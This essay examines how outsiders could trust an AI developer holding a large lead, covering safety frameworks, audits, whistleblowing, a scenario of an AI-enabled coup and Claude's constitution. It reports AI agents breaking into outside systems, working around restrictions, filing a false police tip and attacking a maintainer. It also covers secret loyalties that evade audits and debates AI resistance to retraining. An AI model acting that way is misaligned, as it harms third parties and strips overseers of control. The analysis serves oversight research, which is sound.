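Sharing code narrows a lead because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data. The leader then has less time for safety work, and rivals may overtake it if the safe version of its system runs, say, a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

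Sharing code also makes it harder for one developer to dominate, which was Elon Musk's stated reason for wanting OpenAI to be open. But it keeps a developer from misusing its lead mostly by removing that lead. Someone who wants a careful developer to stay ahead needs it to be open in ways that help outsiders trust it without helping competitors copy its work.

Openness about safety methods could let outsiders help make AI systems safer. Bostrom suggests that outsiders can help more with safety than with capability, because developers find it easier to fool themselves about safety. Developers soon notice when a system can't do its job, but a dangerous flaw may stay hidden for years. Outsiders may also care more about safety than about improving one company's product. But if a developer is unusually careful, outsiders might make it less careful.

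Openness about capabilities is harder to judge. In the 2013 race model, the danger was lowest when nobody knew anyone's capabilities, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races were usually safer when rivals knew each other's. Bostrom adds that openness helps a government see when to take over a project. A developer might therefore hide its progress to stay independent, even if it didn't plan to misuse anything.

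One compromise is to show a model to the government first, so that officials can learn about it without rivals getting the details. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The public release followed on 9 July. But the White House later decided not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), so the public has to trust the government's tests as well as the company.

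Openness about goals hardly helps rivals catch up, but it also proves little by itself, since an untrustworthy developer can publish attractive goals too. Bostrom warns that a policy of openness is not a credible promise to share advanced AI if the developer can later reverse it. OpenAI reversed its own policy of openness. In 2017, Bostrom described openness as part of OpenAI's brand, but by July 2026, Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, counted OpenAI among the American companies with closed models.

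### What outsiders need to know about a leader

For a developer with a large lead, the most important thing to check is probably what it does with models it hasn't released. Many existing checks happen around a model's release, so they could miss this. Outsiders would need to know how capable the best internal model is, who can give it instructions, and whether anyone can use it with its safeguards switched off.

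Unreleased models can also cause accidents. According to Hiscott and colleagues, the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other companies in 2026 were working in internal environments that were supposed to be secure. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some OpenAI employees warned managers that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The managers replied that tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Outsiders learned of the warnings only after the attack.

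Outsiders also need to know what a developer trains its models to do. Anthropic publishes the principles its models should follow and the standing instructions it gives to its products, so people can compare a model's behaviour with them. But a company could train a different version for its own use, so somebody would have to inspect its training records as well as what it publishes.

Records of how a developer uses its computing power would be a good test of its sincerity. Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders can't see how the company divides its chips between customers, safety research and training the next model. If a developer promised to spend its lead on safety but moved most of its chips to training the next model, the records would show this long before a new product appeared. They might also reveal a large training run that the developer had kept secret.

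Incident reports provide evidence about a developer's competence and honesty. An accident may show that the developer can't control its models, and the developer's response shows whether it discloses facts that make it look bad. To tell slow detection from concealment, outsiders need to know when the developer found out about the accident as well as when it happened.

### How outsiders can find out

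Outsiders can most easily check a company's safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Some of these frameworks lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. At Google DeepMind, for example, it is unclear who could stop a release that executives wanted.

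Frameworks are still somewhat useful because they give outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but the company writes that standard and can change it when it becomes inconvenient.

Outside testers are good at finding out what a model can do, but they can test only the version the company gives them, usually shortly before release. A developer could pass every test on its public models while using a much stronger one in-house.

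Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company and have continuing access to its staff, records and internal models, would see more. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions that OpenAI has promised to let in such third-party monitors. The closest example so far is probably the work of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI brought it in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. This was real scrutiny, but METR arrived after the damage and at the company's invitation. Evaluators who depend on the company for access may also hesitate to criticise it, so a permitting party should ask who can end that access.

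Employees are best placed to notice bad intentions. If a chief executive asked for a version of a model with no restrictions, the engineers who received the request would know, but it wouldn't show up in a test of the model. Those engineers need protection if they are to report it. The Future of Life Institute says Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable on paper, but that Meta undermines it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. The institute advises Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to create and publicise whistleblowing policies.

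Companies also have secrets worth keeping. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that in October 2026 OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI arrested. A company facing such threats can't let employees send anything to anyone. But it could let them take concerns to a named public official without its permission. This would protect most of its secrets, and managers wouldn't decide which complaints get out.

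Whistleblowing would also become less reliable as a lead grew. If AI systems did most of the work, fewer people would know what the company was doing. Outsiders would then depend more on evaluators and on records that the company couldn't alter.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights and report on safety. The most systematic check on those promises is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

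They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers answered each question for each company, using what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with colleagues.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 for the other ten companies.

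Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing private information with the government, through an agreement that gave official testers access to their models. Only Anthropic said it had a programme to detect insider threats. But OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide enough evidence that they gave their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection did.

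Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, two scored one third of full marks, and three scored two thirds. These scores average 16.7 percent, which matches the 17 percent the paper gives in one place but not the 22.9 percent it gives in another.

The study measures what companies disclose, which is only a rough guide to what they do. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures private, so a company could keep a promise and still score zero. A company could also score well while behaving badly, because Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and news reports and gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that contradicted it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption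 on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

Some high scores are very weak evidence that companies kept their promises. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. Much of the difficulty in scoring came from vague promises. A company that has committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams" can claim to have kept that promise after doing almost anything.

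A bigger limitation for judging whether to permit a lead is that the companies never made the most relevant promises. None of the 30 questions covers how a company uses unreleased models internally or what would stop its leaders from using them to gain power, so even a perfect score would mostly be evidence about the risk of accidents.

### What the safety index adds

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, grades companies against what experts think they should be doing, including things they never promised. For the July 2026 edition of its index, staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. The table combines the latest grades with the overall scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*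 (2025). A score of 4 is an A and 2 is a C.

| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
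| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of AI systems far more capable than today's. No company scored above a D+ in this category, which is the one most directly relevant to an accident by a developer with a huge lead. The panel doubted that companies could rely on methods for detecting dangerous behaviour, since a developer that detects a problem may still be unable to prevent it.

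The governance grades are more relevant to misuse. Anthropic got a B and OpenAI a C, although OpenAI's formal structure gives public officials more power to intervene. The grades cover four indicators, including how a company treats whistleblowers, so they don't measure how easily someone could remove its chief executive.

Small changes in the scores are probably not meaningful, even when they would change a company's grade. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. The institute uses more indicators than it did in 2025, and the experts choose how much weight to give each one. Their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The large gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is harder to dismiss. xAI is near the bottom, so the gap isn't simply between American and Chinese companies.

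eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Events soon illustrated this. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, when OpenAI had the best grade for assessing risks, a C+. The attack on Hugging Face came in July. A company can run more tests than its competitors and still lose control of the models it is testing.

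### Promises that companies weakened or kept

The most important promises that developers had weakened or dropped by June 2026 were their promises to pause. In earlier versions of its main safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause on its own if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index, told Krishan that under the newest version, the company would consider such a pause only if competitors paused too. OpenAI added similar conditions, while Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their promises entirely.

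The companies can reasonably argue that a careful company that stops during a close race may lose the lead to a careless one, so a promise to stop whatever happens could make everyone less safe. But they knew they had rivals when they made the promise, and Anthropic had presented its policy as a commitment rather than a forecast. Others will now trust these companies' promises less when they concern situations that are still years away.

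Competition would also be a much weaker excuse for a developer far ahead of everyone. A developer that wants to reassure people about a large lead should therefore say what it promises to do when no rival is close enough to overtake it, how large a lead triggers the promise, and who measures the lead. According to Krishan, when the companies recently called for a joint pause, they didn't name a trigger or anyone to judge whether it had been met.

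Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also abandoned their bans on military use. A company can have good reasons to work with a democratic government, but these companies' customers and staff had no vote on the change. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Dario Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Even the developer may be unable to check how a powerful customer uses its models.

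Anthropic did keep a promise in February 2026, when it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models. It cited its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and lost the contract. This shows that the company would give up money and official favour to keep a limit it had set. That is more convincing than a published principle, but giving up a decisive advantage would be far harder.

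OpenAI has also kept some promises. It gives outside testers more access than most companies do and regularly publishes reports on malicious uses of its models. Both commitments are worthwhile, but neither would do much to restrain OpenAI's leaders.

Other cases are hard to classify. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes (covered in Dent, 17 August 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*, updated 18 August).

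A company can keep a team's name after moving most of its staff, or close the team and have others do its work just as well. Outsiders would need to know whether the same tests are still run, by as many people and with the same power to delay a release. OpenAI could show this by publishing the details for the periods before and after the reorganisation. So far, the reorganisation is better evidence that outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has reduced its safety work than that it has, for which the evidence is weak.

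### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 8 October, the researchers published a letter denying wrongdoing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) says they addressed it to three groups that oversee or advise on safety, including the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release.

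OpenAI responded the next day. According to ABC News, the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It described a breach of trust but didn't say what the three had shared.

Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. They also worried that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

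Both sides may be describing the same conversations. A researcher could honestly believe a document was safe to give to METR while the company honestly believed it wasn't. OpenAI also had a real reason to worry about leaks. But a company that wanted to silence critics would give the same explanation, so the statement is little help in judging whether OpenAI wanted to.

Whoever is right, any other OpenAI employee who notices a danger now has to consider that they might lose their job for talking to an invited investigator. The three researchers could at least publish their account and attract press attention, but a junior engineer with one worrying document might decide to say nothing.

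OpenAI's safety committee could reduce this damage by examining the evidence itself and publishing as much of its conclusion as security allows. It could also state in advance what employees may tell outside investigators. The researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit third-party monitors, who would be much less useful if staff were afraid to talk to them.

### Anthropic's reports on its own models

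Between July and October 2026, Anthropic had to decide how much to reveal about harm done by its own models. By 9 September it had disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

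Anthropic (2026) concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It did not blame everything on the setup, and it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

On 9 October, the company reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

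The false tip had been marked as spam, so it might never have become public if Anthropic had kept quiet. That makes the disclosure fairly good evidence of honesty. Admitting to a break-in that the victim was about to discover would have been much weaker evidence. But Anthropic published its first reports when OpenAI's agents were already attracting attention, which probably made the reports less embarrassing.

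The delay is evidence about Anthropic's competence. The company took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. In the meantime, the police might have acted on false information. The actions were fairly conspicuous because they took place on other people's websites. A company that is slow to notice them would probably be slower to notice an AI system quietly doing something wrong on the company's own computers.

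A two-month delay would be far more serious for a developer with a growing lead. In Cotra's example, research becomes ten times faster, so two months would bring as much progress as 20 months do now. The developer might use a misbehaving model to build a successor before noticing the misbehavior.

OpenAI's record over the same period looks worse. Its agents accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI didn't notice, and researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions. According to Görgen, a strong critic of the companies, OpenAI learned in August that an agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal in June. It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and days later left the case off its published list of incidents. It also admitted to another intrusion on 20 September, weeks after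 announcing new safeguards.

Discoveries by outsiders can help estimate how many incidents a company misses. Suppose independent researchers found ten incidents and the company already knew about four of them. The company would then seem to detect about 40 percent of its incidents, so a published list of 20 would suggest a true total of about 50. The estimate assumes that outsiders are equally likely to find incidents the company knows about and ones it doesn't. They are much less likely to find anything that happens entirely inside the company.

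Misuse by the developer's own leaders would usually have no outside victim who could notice a strange login or a false tip, at least at first. The people deciding what to disclose might also be the people responsible. Anthropic's reports are therefore good reason to believe what it says about its accidents, but less reason to expect that it would report misuse by its own leaders.

### The September pledge and its auditors

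The White House accord of 29 September 2026 encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an external auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said this committee is each company's own board. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports. The signatories called the accord "morally binding".

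An audit could still improve safety. Directors don't want their company to cause a disaster, and an independent auditor might tell them about problems that managers had played down. At OpenAI, an auditor might have told the board about inadequate monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face.

The arrangement is much weaker against misuse. At Anthropic, Dario and Daniela Amodei both sit on the board that would receive the report. If an auditor found that a chief executive was using internal models to gain power, the chief executive could be among the first to know. The other directors could act, but they could also keep the report secret, in which case a government deciding whether to permit the company's lead might never see it.

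Washington has since made the audits more definite. At its first meeting in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force asked Emil Michael, an official, to set up ways to report incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the force gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

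OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would help define how companies report incidents. The three companies understand the technology better than most officials do, so their advice would be useful. But OpenAI would be helping to decide which incidents all companies should list, after leaving the Medicare break-in off its own list.

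The value of the new audits will depend on what the auditors can see and to whom they can report. An auditor who reads only the company's policies and tests its public models would add little to the existing indexes, but one with access to internal models, training records and staff could check nearly everything needed to decide whether to allow the head start. The auditor would also need the right to report serious findings to a public authority without the board's permission, and protection from dismissal for doing so.

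## Can the AI systems themselves be kept from serving a few people?

An auditor who uncovers a plot by a developer's leaders still needs other people to stop it. In the past, people who wanted to seize power also needed soldiers to hold the streets, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the country running, and any of these could refuse, warn somebody or do the job badly.

Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If the plot needs only ten people, the chance is 90 percent. Real people are less independent, because they are afraid and copy one another. Plenty of brutal regimes have found enough helpers. But replacing those helpers with AI systems could remove even this imperfect check.

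A thousand copies of one AI model would also be a weaker check than a thousand people. The copies share the same training, so if one would obey an order, the others probably would too. Much therefore depends on how a developer trains a few models and who can change that training.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are most likely to use such systems to seize power, even in established democracies. They identify three risk factors: AI systems that are loyal to institutional leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

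AI systems could be made openly loyal to institutional leaders. A head of state could press for military AI systems to put his or her orders first, even when those orders were illegal. Competition with other countries could lead the armed forces to adopt such systems before anyone had built proper safeguards. In civilian government, loyal AI systems could help a leader watch and censor opponents. After a coup, they could replace striking workers and eventually even the coup's supporters.

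A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group that has been trained into an AI system. Cotra's example, an AI that a company sells to the state but that really serves the chief executive, would have one. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI projects, who could tell an AI workforce to build the loyalty into the next generation of models without any other person knowing. Those models could pass it on to their successors, some of which might end up controlling weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", test models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

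Exclusive access means that a few executives or officials keep the most capable systems for themselves, perhaps citing security. They could then use these systems to hack into the army's existing robots, or to develop weapons without human engineers who might expose them. They might not need to control much of the army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

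A large head start makes exclusive access more likely. It also makes secret loyalties harder to find, since other systems may not be good enough to check the leader's.

### A coup in the 2030s

Davidson and colleagues end their summary with a short story that combines the three factors. In 2030, the US government puts frontier AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project has an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

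In one scenario, the head of an AI project begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He gives the order, and each generation of systems builds the loyalty into the next. Outside organisations test the systems and find nothing, because the project is so far ahead of them. The armed forces then install the systems in drones, tanks and communication networks.

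When the president tries to escalate a conflict with another country, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The generals can't override them. Reeves declares himself head of state and promises a "more rational governance structure".

Reeves starts out wanting to keep a dangerous technology away from people he distrusts, not to become a dictator, so a background check might well have cleared him. The best time to stop him is when he replaces his staff. At that point he hasn't yet done anything clearly illegal, and his superiors may see only a project getting more efficient.

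The story works only if several things go wrong together. The armed forces have to depend on one supplier and have no independent way to switch off the robots. The loyalty also has to survive every generation. With a 90 percent chance of surviving each one, it would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten, although Reeves's AI workforce could check for failures and repair them.

### Written rules for models and their users

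One remedy is to write rules for what AI systems must not help with and what officials must not ask them to do. A developer can write such rules for its own models, but limiting a government's use also requires that government's agreement, which the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic. An article from the University of Oxford cites the dispute as a reason to develop effective safeguards outside the company.

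Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader can't remove every safeguard alone. If the developer enforces its terms of service by technical means, for example, a president who wants a more obedient model needs the developer's cooperation. That safeguard doesn't restrain the developer, which controls it.

Anthropic has tried to write rules that would also restrain Anthropic itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model, and Anthropic uses it in training. Claude is meant to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. The constitution counts a takeover by Anthropic or its employees among the most catastrophic outcomes, and it lists hidden loyalties in AI systems as an illegitimate way to gain power.

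To judge whether someone is gaining power legitimately, Claude should consider whether the methods are fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can check the result, and whether the person is acting openly. If Claude is persuaded that the world would be better off with one group far more powerful than the rest, it should suspect that somebody has manipulated it. This rule is sensible for dealing with leaders like Reeves, who would have good arguments.

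An absolute ban covers only severe and flagrant attempts to seize power. In other cases Claude has to use judgement, which is harder when a leader gains power gradually and every step looks lawful. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge, in discussing a case of fraud, that Claude often knows little about the wider situation and can't always check what people tell it. An AI fixing software for a fleet of drones may not know who will command them.

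The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* calls Anthropic's constitution "the most sophisticated corporate AI governance document ever published". But it has a serious gap as a limit on Anthropic, because Anthropic wrote it for its mainline, general-access models and says some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A chief executive planning a coup would presumably use an internal model. Anthropic could close much of this gap by promising that the constitution's rules on seizing power apply to every model it trains, including those it never releases.

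Anthropic can also rewrite Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make amendments difficult, because people have barely begun to debate the text and circumstances will change quickly. But he finds that Anthropic hasn't addressed who is in charge of amendments. The company could stay free to correct mistakes and still promise to publish any change to the rules on seizing power before training a model on it.

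*The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) objects that calling Anthropic's document for Claude a constitution may obscure who has power over the model and who is accountable for it. A country's constitution can restrain its government because courts and voters can enforce it against the government's wishes. Anthropic writes, interprets and amends Claude's constitution itself, so the document is closer to a detailed statement of intent. It is still worth having, because employees ordered to train a disloyal model could point to it when they refused.

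### Whether models follow the rules

Anthropic admits that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes. Anthropic (2026) reported in the summer that its researchers had looked for harmful behaviour by AI agents under controlled conditions and found some. The report also describes a case from ordinary use, in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting package, rejected code written by an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Anthropic's reports from July to October add cases in which Claude itself worked around restrictions when it should have stopped.

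These failures mostly involve pursuing a task too hard, so they are only indirect evidence about whether Claude would refuse to help Anthropic's leaders seize power. That is difficult to test because if researchers invent a plot to see what the model does, the model may recognise the test. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is watching, but this doesn't establish that training has achieved it.

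Outsiders also cannot see the training. Askell told Lawfare that one purpose of publishing the constitution is to help people tell intended behaviour from mistakes. This helps only readers who already believe that Anthropic trains its models on the published document and on nothing that conflicts with it. A company that had secretly trained a model to favour its chief executive would also call the behaviour a mistake if anyone noticed.

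*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* records recommendations from about 15 people working on AI safety, who discussed the constitution the evening after it came out. One recommendation was that Anthropic be more open about how it trains Claude's character. For deciding whether to trust a developer with a large lead, that would be more useful than a better constitution, because outsiders could compare what the company says it wants with what it rewards in training.

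### Audits for hidden loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. People could discover this because the model did it regularly. It is evidence that a publicly sold model can give one person special weight without disclosing this to its users. However, the behavior may not have been deliberate, and looking up someone's opinions is very different from helping him take over a country.

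A loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances is much harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, researchers trained small open models to behave normally except in certain narrow situations, where the models would encourage extreme and harmful acts in favour of a particular politician. They tried several existing black-box auditing methods, in which the auditor can study a model only through its responses. Auditors who didn't know whom the model served could hardly distinguish it from an ordinary one. Those who knew did better, but detection remained low overall.

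Checking the training data worked better. Auditors should therefore ask for the data and proof that it is complete, which the developer would have to provide voluntarily or be required to provide by law. They should probably also test by name for loyalty to the most obvious people, starting with the chief executive, the founders and the head of state. These results come from small models that researchers built as examples for study, so nobody knows how well a leading developer could hide a loyalty, or how well auditors with full access could find one.

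Suppose that 5 percent of developers in the leader's position would plant a secret loyalty, and that an audit catches 30 percent of those who do and never raises a false alarm. A clean result would lower the chance of a secret loyalty from 5 percent to about 3.6 percent. If the audit caught 90 percent, a clean result would lower it to about 0.5 percent. Even the weaker audit might deter people, because a chief executive in a comfortable position would be risking a lot by accepting a 30 percent chance of exposure.

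Audits are most useful early, before AI systems do most of the work of building and checking their successors. After that, a loyalty in one generation could corrupt the checks on the next, as it does in the Reeves story. Auditors would also need tools that don't come from the developer they are auditing. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as open questions whether examining a model's internal workings can reveal such loyalties and whether anyone can remove them afterwards.

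### Logs and divided authority

A developer can also make it hard for one person to misuse its AI systems secretly. It could log every instruction anyone gives its most capable models, in a form no executive can delete. It could also require several people from different parts of the company to approve any change to a model's training or any use of a model without safeguards. These measures would separate powers inside the company, and would have exposed Reeves when he first asked for loyal successors.

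The chief executive has to agree to these limits, or the board or the government has to impose them. The people who share the authority need some independence from the chief executive. If the chief executive hires, pays and can dismiss all of them, he or she may still decide alone, even under a rule requiring three signatures. Nobody could read all the logs of a large AI workforce, so another AI system would have to search them. If it were a copy of the system that produced them, it might have the same hidden loyalty. A model from a rival company would be safer, though the developer would worry about exposing its own secrets to that company.

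Leaders can corrupt this remedy while appearing to support it. A commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* imagined politicians responding to the danger by installing allies to supervise the AI companies, so that any coup would be by their own side. Another commenter feared hackers as much as executives, because an outsider could also take control by impersonating a trusted person or altering the training code. Requiring several approvals also helps against outsiders, who would have to deceive or hack more than one person.

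Developers make "helpful-only" models, which do whatever anyone asks, partly to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. These models are an obvious target for misuse. One reader asked why a company should make them at all, if a model's refusals are a main defence against misuse. The reply was that companies could plausibly do without them for internal work, make them only when a test required one, and delete them afterwards. Outsiders would still have to verify the deletion, since a single surviving copy could be enough for misuse.

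Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms meant to stop its own official channels from training and using Claude harmfully, and hopes to make them easier for outsiders to trust. Claude's constitution doesn't explain how these mechanisms work. It does say that a group inside the company that bypasses the official process would have no legitimate authority over Claude, and that Claude should no longer support that group's attempts at oversight. Claude can follow this rule only if it can tell official instructions from unofficial ones, which depends on the company having secure approvals and records.

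### Wider access to advanced systems

If a president, a legislature, the courts and several companies all have AI of similar quality, it will be harder for any one of them to overpower the rest. Legislators could have their own AI examine an order or a budget for signs of a power grab. For this to happen, the developer has to give up some of its advantage and the government has to allow that. Both can object on security grounds, and their objections will sometimes be valid.

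In the spring of 2026, Anthropic considered its Mythos model too dangerous for general release. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a model makes some kinds of coup more plausible by reducing the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. Keeping the model private leaves that power with Anthropic and whomever it chooses, while publishing it gives the power to everyone, including criminals. Anthropic's Glasswing programme was a compromise that gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers did.

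A similar programme could help to prevent coups if the selected organisations included some with reason to distrust one another, such as opposing parties in a legislature. But a developer that can choose who gets access can usually withdraw it, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. It could also share one model while keeping a better one for itself. Cotra's proposal that companies must offer for sale any model they use internally would deal with the second problem if somebody could verify that companies complied.

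### Should an AI be able to refuse its owners?

Training an AI to refuse illegitimate orders means training it to judge which orders are legitimate, and it may judge badly. It could refuse a lawful order in an emergency, or a foreign spy could persuade it that an elected government had carried out a coup. Some readers of *AI-enabled coups* worried more that if developers gave a very powerful AI fixed values and it acted on them whatever people wanted, a mistake in those values might be impossible to correct. One reader expected such an AI to take over almost immediately, since it could not otherwise enforce its values on people who disagreed.

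The best reply is that an AI can refuse to help without resisting correction. Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a conscientious objector. Claude may decline to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it should not lie, sabotage work or copy itself elsewhere to stop its legitimate overseers from retraining it or shutting it down. In *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Askell told Valentine (2026) that it is important for models to be very responsive to human oversight "right now". The constitution supports this by comparing four possible outcomes of training.

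| | The AI has good values | The AI has bad values |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts correction | People lose very little | People can prevent a disaster |
| It resists correction | People may avoid a catastrophe, but only by luck | The result could be catastrophic |

This is a strong argument as long as the people making the corrections mean well. If they don't, an AI with good values that accepts correction could also lead to a bad outcome, because they could retrain it until it stopped refusing them. The constitution's exception for groups that bypass the official process wouldn't clearly apply if Anthropic's leaders controlled that process and used it to order the retraining. Claude would be free to object to the retraining, but its successor might not object to what the leaders wanted.

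An AI that resisted its developer's attempts to retrain it would close this loophole, but that seems much too dangerous given how often current models misjudge what they are allowed to do. It is safer to divide authority over training, so that the people who would benefit from a more obedient model can't order one alone. A model's refusal can still stop an official, an employee or a thief who has access to the model but can't retrain it, and it can force a corrupt leader to take an extra step that other people might notice.

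An attempted human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. One reader suggested that a human takeover might even be welcome if it were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because it would end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. Another replied that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI almost completely, since most of the people who might have supervised it would oppose the plan. Without their supervision, the AI could keep the power for itself.

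## Is a company, a government or a coalition the safest holder of a lead?

Whether anyone can stop the misuse of a lead depends partly on who holds it. A court can order a company to switch off a model, and the police will enforce the order. If a government holds the lead, the court has to rely on police who work for that government. A coalition of governments has several police forces and armies under different leaders. Those leaders might resist one another's attempts to take over, but they might also protect their joint advantage against everyone else.

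### How the three compare

| | Company | Elected government | Coalition of democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Nobody elected it | Its own citizens elected it, but foreigners did not | More people have a vote, though most of the world still doesn't |
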